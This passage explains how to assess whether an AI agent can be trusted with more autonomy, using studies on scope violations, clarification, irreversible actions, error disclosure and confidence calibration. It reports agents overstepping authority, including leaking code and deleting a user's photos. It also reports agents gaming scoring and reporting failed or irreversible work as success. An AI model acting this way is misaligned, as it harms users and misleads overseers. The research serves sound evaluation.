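Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability ensures reliability only at the limit of perfect accuracy. A model that never failed would be perfectly consistent, and could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. Current models are far from that limit on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. Until models reach it, two agents with equal accuracy can fail in different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which people can identify and avoid assigning to it, while the other fails on a different set every time.

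The reply is sound, but the objection also has some force below 100% success. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can score as low as 0.64 for outcome consistency, while at 99.9% the lowest possible score is 0.996. Higher accuracy therefore limits how inconsistent an agent can be on the tasks where accuracy was measured, but it does not guarantee consistency when requests are reworded or tools change.

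Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, and an agent that can take several routes may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and let users weight, exclude or reinterpret each dimension. For refunds, the shop should want consistent decisions but needn't care whether every letter is worded the same way. The shop should settle the weights before seeing the results, because a seller who chooses them afterwards can exclude the dimensions on which the agent does badly.

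### Staying within scope

How an agent reaches a result can also be evidence for giving it more autonomy. The studies described below examine single runs or compare agents with one another. None tests whether an agent that behaves well in a trial still works reliably months later, so the evidence they provide is indirect.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents did things their users had not authorised. Starting from 44 documented cases, they built 286 tasks, each with a list of what would complete it and what would exceed the user's authorisation. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix, so a test that checked only the result would count this as a success, but the agent also posts the user's sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

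Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models and three scaffolds. In matched tasks, ordinary task pressures led to more violations than malicious instructions planted in what the agent read (23.5% versus 17.6%), so a team that tests only for attacks would miss many violations.

Violation rates did not correlate with task completion rates. Combinations of model and scaffold that completed 93% to 97% of tasks exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. A good record of correct refunds therefore doesn't show that an agent stays within scope, and the shop has to track both.

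An agent's restraint may also depend on how its instructions are written. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords, and checked logs and files for actions outside the job. With one model in the Claude Code scaffold, agents never overstepped on 76 tasks whose instructions spelled out the permitted scope. When the researchers removed only that passage, the rate of overstepping rose to 17.1%. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger set of tasks where other features also varied, but an agent that stays in scope during testing may still be following written limits that real users won't supply.

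An agent may stay within bounds because of its scaffold rather than its model. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, a scaffold that prompts for approval before continuing, and in 27.7% inside Claude Code. A team that saw only the OpenHands figure and removed the approval prompts would lose what had kept the agent within bounds.

Some violations also don't show up in outcomes. In a pilot study of security agents, *ScopeBench* (2026) reports that a mechanical check of submitted answers found violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of trials. A second review of full logs found 331 more violations in runs where the agent had submitted nothing.

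### Asking when instructions are unclear

If a customer writes "please sort out my last order", the refund agent can ask what is wrong, state an assumption and proceed, or guess. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies agents' replies to vague requests into these three categories. An agent that just stops fits none of them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for running software systems, separates stops that ask for the missing information from silent failures, which leave the work undone and tell the user nothing.

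The best evidence that asking the user helps comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% when they did not. After adjustment for the model, scaffold, reasoning effort and type of work, consulting the user was still associated with 40% lower odds of exceeding authority. But the researchers did not assign agents to ask or not to ask, and agents may have asked more often on tasks where the boundary was easier to notice. The user was also a simulation that always refused improper proposals, whereas an employee with three hundred refunds to review might approve an improper one.

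*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that if agents received the information they requested, task completion would rise by 15.4 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but compliance would rise by only 4.5 points when the limits were unclear. Asking seems to help agents complete the right task more than it helps them stay within their limits.

A high rate of questions is weak evidence by itself for more autonomy. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask for clarification either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. In the simulated workplace of *AutoBuddy* (2026), agents stopped to ask in 28.9% of the tasks they carried out in business systems, often because they mistook two separate requests about one account for a contradiction. Someone who only counted questions could mistake that misunderstanding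 for care.

A better test mixes clear and vague requests, then scores whether the agent asked when it should have. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask, reports that 85.6% of vague requests prompted a question and that the decision whether to ask was correct for 84% of all requests. Methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in accuracy. The shop should track how often the agent is right about whether to ask, and also check whether the answers changed what it did.

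### Stopping before irreversible steps

Anthropic's Claude Cowork deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs while tidying a user's desktop. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), the user could not see which files it was deleting until the folder was gone. If it had stopped before deleting anything, the user could have noticed the mistake.

Researchers measure this behaviour by giving agents an explicit way to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) added an option to quit the task and tested 12 models on 144 high-stakes scenarios. The models showed a strong "compulsion to act", but clear instructions about when to quit made the outcomes substantially safer. Quitting prevents any harm the next action would have caused, but quitting under such instructions is not evidence that the agent would stop without them, or that its other decisions are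 sound.

Agents may also stop at one irreversible step and miss another that looks less dangerous. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an instruction that begins with archiving a limited set of records and escalates to mass deletion. The agent carried it out and reported success without mentioning that the deletion was irreversible. In another case, Gemini 3 Flash published an internal analysis to a mass audience without asking for confirmation. Publishing deletes nothing, so an agent that had learned to be careful with deletions might treat it as routine.

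An agent that stops before every irreversible step will pass any test made up only of faulty requests. The shop could instead test it on ten proper and ten faulty requests to delete an account, using a copy of the database. If it stops at all twenty, it hasn't shown that it can tell them apart, and an employee still has to examine every request. If it stops at nine of the faulty requests and one of the proper ones, that is some reason to let it handle more requests alone, at least while deleted accounts can still be recovered.

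### Disclosing errors

To test disclosure, a tester takes errors that someone other than the agent already knows about and counts how many the agent reports without being asked. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an account of a research agent that improves itself, the operator found four incidents in which agents gamed the scoring of their tasks. In two of them, the agents had described the exploit in their reports or notes before the operator found it in the scores. Some agents also reported faults in the operator's software that they could have exploited. Four incidents are too few to estimate a disclosure rate, but they show that reading an agent's notes can reveal problems with little effort.

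If the agent discloses its own mistakes that the employee checking its work would have missed, its track record becomes more accurate and the shop can learn from it sooner. There is no comparable evidence that agents that admit more errors go on to make fewer.

Agents can disclose only the errors they notice, and they miss most of their errors. An agent may therefore honestly report no problems and still be wrong. *FeatureArc* (2026) had coding agents build software in successive stages. After a failed stage, the agents didn't notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They repaired 34 of the 50 errors they noticed.

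Agents sometimes acknowledge a problem without acting on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found 68 failed runs whose logs contained evidence that the agent was making a mistake before the effects appeared. Agents acted on the evidence in seven of these runs. In another 19, they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents can also attach the same cautious paragraph to every report, which doesn't help readers tell which reports have problems. The shop should give credit for disclosures that are specific and correct, and that lead to a correction or reach a person in time to make one.

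### Why rank, fluency and confidence are weak evidence

A benchmark rank is usually based on average success in one run per task, with one scaffold and one wording of each task. That average doesn't show which tasks the agent would fail on another run, or what it did along the way. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of tasks, so they would rank almost level by completion, but GLM 5.3 exceeded its authority in 23.7% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15.4%. Rank is still a reasonable way to choose which agents to try.

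Fluent writing is even weaker evidence, because a model can explain a policy that doesn't exist as clearly as one that does. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He relied on this and bought a full-price ticket, but the airline refused the refund because its actual policy didn't allow claims after travel. A tribunal held the airline responsible. The chatbot's answer expressed no uncertainty, so the customer had no reason to check it.

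On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' stated confidence separated successes from failures no better than chance. Passing a test is also weak evidence if the agent wrote the test. In *FeatureArc*, when a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the software passed the researchers' hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. If the previous stage had failed, the figure fell to 24.5%.

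## How is an agent's confidence in its own work measured, and why is that hard?

If the refund agent's confidence were high on the claims it settles correctly and low on the rest, the shop could let it pay the high-confidence claims on its own and send the others to an employee. To test this, the shop needs a way to get confidence estimates from the agent, a set of claims with known outcomes, and a measure of how well the two match.

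### Four ways to obtain an estimate

The simplest way to measure an agent's confidence is to prompt it to state its chance of success as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model and takes almost no extra compute. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents once, at the end of each run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had research agents state a number at every step.

Confidence can also be estimated from token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every token that could come next. Perplexity is high when the model assigned low probabilities to the tokens it wrote, and entropy is high when it spread the probability over many candidates. This method doesn't require asking the agent how confident it is, but it does require access to the probabilities. Li and colleagues tested only models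 with published weights because closed models don't provide these probabilities.

Another measure is how often the answers agree when the agent runs the same task several times. Eight runs cost eight times as much as one, and the estimate isn't ready until they have all finished. The refund agent would have to do this on a copy of the shop's systems, or it might pay the same customer eight times. The answers can also agree and still be wrong, if the agent misreads the returns policy in the same way every time.

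The last method is a probe, a small classifier that predicts success from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). A probe needs access to those activations and examples with known outcomes. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on a model's final layer, but it separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. A second language model trained to judge the answers did better, but that approach requires training and running two models.

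Token probabilities suit short answers better than long tasks. Even a short answer can be worded in several ways, and the probability is split among them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which mean the same thing. In a long task, most tokens have little to do with whether the task will succeed. The refund agent may assign a high probability to "your refund is on its way" after any payment, even if the money went to a fraudster. When a model reasons before it answers, it usually commits to an answer before it finishes reasoning. Damani and colleagues found that the final answer then gets a high probability whether it is right or wrong.

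Training can make entropy, a measure of uncertainty in a model's token choices, a worse predictor of success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a small model's entropy initially predicted success better than its stated confidence did in three simulated environments. After training, entropy was about six times lower, and in two of the environments the model's token choices were more certain in failed runs than in successful ones. On the research tasks of Li and colleagues, confidence stated at the end separated successes from failures better than every token measure for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

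### From knowing an answer to finishing a task

Kadavath and colleagues studied two confidence estimates for single questions. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when a new prompt shows it an answer it proposed and asks whether that answer is true. For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained an extra output on the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of its answers would be correct.

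After a model was trained on trivia to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows an answer, its estimates still helped separate the arithmetic and programming questions it could answer from those it couldn't. But the estimates were poorly calibrated on these subjects. P(IK) might also measure how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's.

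An agent can know every relevant fact and still fail, because a tool breaks or an early mistake spoils later steps. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, therefore replaced "I know" with "I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent using model M succeeds at task t | I)

I is the information available when someone asks for a confidence estimate. For a trivia question, it is only the question. For a software repair, it could be the bug report, a half-finished run or the finished patch. Kaddour and colleagues gave each of these in turn to a second agent using the same model and asked it to estimate the repair's chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

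Hathidara asked the working agent itself, at every step, to estimate the chance that the whole run would succeed, which differs from the chance that the current step is right. The refund agent might find the correct order, apply the correct policy and then pay the wrong account. High confidence in its first two steps would be justified but of no use to the shop.

### Three measures, and an agent that always says 35%

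Let c be the agent's stated confidence on a run, between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), sort the N runs into bins by stated confidence. For each bin, take the gap between its average confidence c̄ and its success rate ȳ, then weight the gap by the number of runs n in the bin:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |ȳ − c̄|

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

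Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

Zero is the best value of both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a simpler meaning than its name suggests. Pair every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

A score of 1 means that every success outranks every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

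Suppose three agents each attempt the same 20 difficult fraud claims, and each settles 7 of them correctly.

| Agent | Stated confidence and results | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 35% on all 20 claims (7 correct) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Informative | 80% on 5 claims (4 correct), 20% on 15 (3 correct) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Inflated | 100% on 5 claims (4 correct), 80% on 15 (3 correct) | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

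The flat agent is perfectly calibrated because it gives every claim 35% confidence and succeeds on 35% of them. But the shop can't use that confidence to choose which claims to delegate, since any cutoff accepts all 20 or none. With the informative agent, the shop could delegate the five claims marked 80% and get four right. It could do the same with the inflated agent by accepting only claims marked 100%, even though that agent has by far the worst ECE and Brier score.

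The shop could also correct the inflated agent's numbers by reading 100% as 80% and 80% as 20%. Li and colleagues note that any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, so no such correction would help the flat agent. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar case in practice. When they rescaled the estimates for finished patches by GPT-5.2 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, ECE dropped from 0.42 to 0.01, but AUROC stayed at 0.58. The corrected estimates closely matched actual success rates on average but gave little help in choosing which patches to accept.

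ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each of ten bins, while Hathidara used ten bins of equal width. The two methods can give different values for the same data, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

### When and how someone asks

An agent's confidence can change a great deal during a run. Halfway through the research tasks of Li and colleagues, no method achieved an average AUROC above 0.60. By the end, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85. Agents often switched from one line of search to another, on average 8.5 times per run on one web-browsing benchmark, so the confidence they stated during a run often referred to a search they later dropped. Three ways of asking agents for their confidence produced the same pattern.

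Confidence was more informative midway through command-line tasks, where actions leave lasting changes and agents switch direction less often. Three models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. The refund agent's work resembles both kinds of task, since it can repeat a search for an order but can't easily take back a payment. It would be sensible to ask how confident the agent is after it has examined the evidence but before it pays.

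Asking at the end doesn't always work. When Kaddour and colleagues studied software patches, estimates made after the work had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, slightly lower than estimates made before it. In one case, the estimate rose from 45% before the work to 82% after their assessor saw a plausible patch, but the patch failed. The assessor saw only the finished patch, whereas the agents in *Last Step Matters* had the history of their own searches. The tasks and models also differed.

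The wording of the question also affects the estimate. An assessor asked to review another patch gave it an 85% chance of being correct. When told to look for problems first, the assessor found that the program would still leave out the field the patch was supposed to add, and gave 25%. That patch also failed. The shop therefore has to settle the wording and timing of its question before it collects data, and it shouldn't apply a cutoff chosen for one question to a different one.

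### Scores crowded near 100%

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence estimates for Gemini 3 Pro averaged 99% before any work had started. If almost every claim gets 99%, a cutoff at that value accepts almost everything and a higher one rejects almost everything. Ties can also affect the published result. Rabanser and colleagues' printed formula for AUROC gives no credit for ties, so taken literally it would give an agent that always reports the same confidence a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

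Crowding is a problem even when AUROC is high. On the research tasks, Li and colleagues found that about a quarter of failed runs ended with a stated confidence of at least 90%. If the shop let the refund agent pay whenever it was at least 90% confident, the agent would pay out on failures like these. Scores can also crowd at other values. With deliberate randomness turned off, the untrained agent in Hathidara stated a confidence of exactly 50% at the start of each of 64 tasks.

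### Costly grades and wrong answer keys

Measuring confidence requires knowing which runs succeeded. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that calibration data are scarce because each labelled run requires model time, tool use and human evaluation. The paper tries to get more from each run by training a separate calibrator on features of the whole run, such as how confidence changes from step to step. Tests can grade a software patch within minutes, but a fraudulent refund might come to light only weeks later, if at all.

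Grading errors can make an agent look overconfident. Suppose the refund agent states 90% confidence in its decision on each of 100 claims and gets 90 right, but 20 of those are graded as mistakes because the answer key is wrong. The measured success rate is then 70%, and a perfectly calibrated agent seems overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Something similar probably happened on τ-bench's airline tasks, about half of which had errors. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was higher on the verified tasks than on the full set. Among the dimensions of reliability, predictability improved most noticeably, mainly because calibration improved. They attribute this to agents that had confidently solved a task but were marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from removing these errors, because the discarded tasks also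 included ambiguous ones that may have been harder.

A lenient answer key, such as one that counts every refund without a complaint as correct, can instead make an overconfident agent look well calibrated. A good way to check the key is to start with the failures on which the agent was most confident, since each is either an error in the key or the kind of mistake the shop most needs to know about.

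### A hundred tasks are few

Kaddour and colleagues tested three models on 100 software tasks. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the AUROC was 0.62 for estimates made before the work (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 for estimates made after it (0.46 to 0.70). Either estimate could therefore be no better than chance, or both could be moderately good. AUROC compares successes with failures, so it is imprecise when either is scarce, and Gemini 3 Pro had only 22 successes. The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so narrowing these from about 0.12 on each side to 0.03 would take around 1,600 tasks.

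Chance alone also raises expected calibration error (ECE) in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated agent's 100 estimates are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has only ten runs, and its success rate will often differ from the stated confidence by luck. The agent's ECE will average about 0.10, so a measured ECE of 0.10 on 100 tasks with this binning is no evidence of miscalibration.

Counting every step as a separate observation doesn't solve this. All steps of a run share one outcome, so 100 runs with 20 steps each provide only 100 outcomes. Hathidara acknowledges that some of the paper's intervals are too narrow for this reason.

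Step number and output length alone can also produce a high AUROC. In the recorded runs that Hathidara used, a predictor based only on these two had an AUROC of 0.79 in one environment and 0.86 in another, compared with 0.68 and 0.72 for the trained agent's stated confidence. If the refund agent's long runs tend to fail, the shop may learn as much by counting steps as by asking the agent how confident it is, and it should compare the two before paying for anything more elaborate.

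### Training that rewards sounding sure

Developers often train reasoning models by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing, and the model's stated confidence makes no difference. Damani and colleagues argue that this encourages confident guessing. They changed the reward to

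R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its real chance of being right, p. If that chance is 10%, the model earns 0.01 on average by stating 10% and −0.80 by stating 100%. When q equals p, the average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

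Without the first term, leaving only the Brier penalty, a model could get the best possible score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one brings the problem back, even with the first term. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, reported with 50% confidence, would earn about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer reported with 0% confidence.

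*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by taking one that depends on a risk threshold and averaging it over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Averaging over thresholds suits the shop because it needs a higher threshold for laptops than for kettles. Among related methods, *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the Brier score to the probabilities of the number tokens, while *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence stated about the reasoning.

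Damani and colleagues tested their reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require several facts. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. The model's ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the same model trained on correctness alone, and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

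On six other sets of questions, the model's ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the ordinary reward, and 0.21 after training with the new one. Rewarding correctness alone had therefore made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions. The new reward improved it, but an average error of 21 percentage points is still far too large for a shop that wants to pay refunds at 90% confidence.

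Hathidara extended the method from single questions to agents doing simulated household tasks in text. The agent attempted each task six times, and training scored the confidence it stated at each step against the outcome of that attempt. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, without a clear loss in task success.

Much of this improvement came from the agent learning to report low confidence. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, since failed attempts ran much longer, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always reported 5.7% would have had an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.054, as good as the weakest of the trained versions. The AUROC over the first three steps is better evidence of improvement. It rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of these early steps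 with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% led to success, compared with 49% before training.

The agent had learned which tasks it would probably fail. It did not get detectably better at telling successful attempts at the same task from failed ones, although in a second environment it did improve at this during the first few steps. For the shop, recognising difficult claims is enough to route them to an employee, but not to detect a failed attempt at an easy one. The main experiment used one small model and a single training run for each reward, so larger agents may behave differently.

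### Does the number reflect an internal state?

When a person says "I'm not sure", we assume they are reporting doubt, but a model may produce the same words because they are common in similar text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' reports depend on their internal states by changing those states directly. To represent the idea of capital letters, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. Lindsey then added the resulting pattern to the model's activations while the model answered a question about injected "thoughts", to see whether it could detect the change.

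Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials when the pattern had the right strength and was in the right layer. In the illustrated case, the model reported the injected concept before its own output could have revealed it. Some self-reports therefore depend on internal states, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable", and the models may have made up the other details they gave. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also changed hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and identified internal components that influence whether a model reports the change.

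Other experiments compare a model's knowledge of itself with what an outsider could work out. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, which it did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, Song and colleagues asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and each model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. The survey calls the evidence mixed.

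Researchers disagree about whether models can introspect on their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) described a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, and they argued that this was a minimal form of introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) repeated the test with more prompts and found that surface hints in the text swayed the answers. Models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging other models' temperatures.

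Asking a model to rate its own state can change that state. In *Don't Ask* (2026), researchers altered models' internal representations of emotional states, and the models' numerical ratings changed as expected. But the rating question also changed those representations, so the ratings were unreliable measures of the state before the question.

None of these experiments tested whether an agent can detect that a long task is going wrong. A confidence estimate is useful if it predicts the outcome, even if it doesn't come from introspection. But if an agent has no special access to its own chance of failure, another model that reads the same log should predict failure equally well, and the shop could use that model's estimate instead. An estimate based on surface signs, such as a tidy receipt and a polite message, is also easier to manipulate, because a fraudster can supply both.

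## How overconfident are agents, and can the error be corrected?

Agents expect to succeed far more often than they do. Kaddour and colleagues measured the gap on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which contains real software repairs that change an average of 107 lines across four files. Three models each attempted the tasks, and a second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before and after each attempt.

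| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before the work | Average estimate after the work | After the work, when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Across all models and methods, 62% of the confidence estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher. Underconfidence was much rarer, with only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks below 30%. After an ordinary review of the finished patch, 72% of failures had confidence estimates of at least 70%. The three models failed 216 of their 300 attempts, so a team that accepted every patch with an estimate of at least 70% would have accepted about 155 faulty ones.

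Agents are overconfident outside software too. Li and colleagues found that agents doing long web-research tasks were 77% confident on average at the halfway point, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that agents are overconfident because they tend to justify actions they have already committed to. This can't fully explain the overconfidence, because Gemini 3 Pro's estimates were highest before it began work. Training that rewards confident guessing could inflate estimates at any stage.

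### Before and during the work

For all three models, estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC (the chance that a success gets a higher score than a failure) than estimates from an ordinary review afterwards, by 0.02 to 0.09. None of the differences was statistically significant, and if there were no real difference, all three models would still favor the earlier estimates by chance one time in eight. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from how hard the task is.

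Estimating confidence before a task doesn't seem to be better in general. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they answered questions, and the later estimates were usually better. In mathematics, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates rose from 0.50 before answering to 0.79 afterwards. Perhaps this is because a model can check a mathematical answer by working through it again, whereas the patch reviewers could read the code but not run it.

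Kaddour and colleagues also had reviewers read unfinished runs at 25%, 50% and 75% completion. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT-5.2 Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's, including runs that went on to succeed. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 17%, ten points below its true success rate. It fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), so stopping runs when confidence fell would have interrupted good runs at least as readily as bad ones. Gemini 3 Pro may be an exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work, although with only 22 successes this could be chance.

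Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found the opposite drift in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, where the working agents judged their own chances. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of mostly smaller software repairs, and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail. Discrimination between the two therefore improved early in the run, then fell below its starting level as confidence on the failing tasks caught up. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

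The prompts may partly explain the difference between the two studies. Kaddour and colleagues told their reviewers to consider signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked agents whether they would succeed within their limit of 70 tool calls. The models and tasks also differed. A shop can't assume that a rise or fall in confidence shows whether a refund is going well or badly until it has compared such changes with the results of its own claims.

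### What overconfidence does to decisions

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model earned $1 for each accepted contract it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. On average, a model would earn nothing by accepting or declining every contract, and 50 cents per contract offered by accepting only those it could complete. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

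GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half the contracts from the fifth onwards, and made a growing profit. But it did not get better at distinguishing contracts it could complete from those it couldn't. It had some of that ability from the start, but could profit from it only once it stopped accepting nearly everything.

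All the models made roughly rational choices given their stated chances of success. Their losses came from inflated estimates, not risk-seeking. Showing the refund agent its past mistakes might therefore improve its decisions about which claims to take on, but it probably won't make its estimates accurate. Every model in the experiment continued to predict success more than half the time while failing half the time.

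### Telling a reviewer to find bugs

A simple remedy is to tell reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. When Kaddour and colleagues did this, expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, fell for all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of failed patches that got at least 70% confidence fell from 72% to 45%. The cost of each review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

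A reviewer's estimates may fall because it found faults in particular patches or because it lowered its estimates for all of them, which also improves calibration when most patches fail. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 points on bad ones, so the new instructions lowered its estimates without helping it distinguish between the two. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. These two reviewers may have found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

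Newer models have much the same problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models review pairs of programs written for the same request, one correct and one wrong. The reviewers could write and run their own tests. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict with correct and wrong programs alike. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rejected 60% of the wrong programs and 58% of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong program and accepted the correct one in only 19% of pairs.

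This test is harder than most companies would need a reviewer to pass. Both programs in a pair answer the same request, so a reviewer can't improve its score by recognising difficult requests, which was most of what the agents Hathidara trained had learned to do.

Using a different model as the reviewer changes the results but doesn't always improve them. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the three OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong programs. But they also rejected far more of the other models' correct programs than of their own. Kaddour and colleagues tested two models on 25 tasks, and both rated GPT-5.2 Codex's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. Codex had the higher success rate in the main experiment, so some of that preference may have been justified. The reviewer was still overconfident in all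 four combinations of reviewer and author.

Agreement among several models is not much safer. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of tasks before the work began, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. Reviewers instructed to find bugs agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. If the shop paid a refund whenever three agents agreed that it was correct, all three could be making the same mistake.

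### Rescaling the scores

Another remedy leaves the agent alone and corrects its numbers afterwards. Platt scaling uses past runs with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts a stated confidence s into a corrected probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

The constant b moves all the estimates up or down, while a controls how far apart they are. If a is positive, the estimates stay in the same order. This method cut GPT-5.2 Codex's ECE to 0.01, a far larger improvement in calibration than the bug-finding instructions achieved, but left its AUROC unchanged.

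Even uninformative scores can easily produce an ECE as low as 0.01. If good and bad patches get nearly the same confidence, the best-fitting curve is almost flat and gives every patch a probability close to 35%, the overall success rate. The error on new work would probably also be larger, since chance alone typically moves the success rate on 100 new tasks by about four points.

Knowing the correct average can still change what the shop does. Suppose the refund agent states 99% confidence on every $60 kettle refund. If that were accurate, the expected loss would be 60 cents per claim, and a $1.50 check would not be worthwhile. Past claims show that the agent gets only 95% right, which raises the expected loss to $3, so the shop should check every kettle refund. Rescaling the confidence to 95% corrects the policy for kettles as a group, but it doesn't identify which refunds are wrong, because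 every claim still has the same score. To check only some of the claims, the shop needs scores that differ between good and bad refunds.

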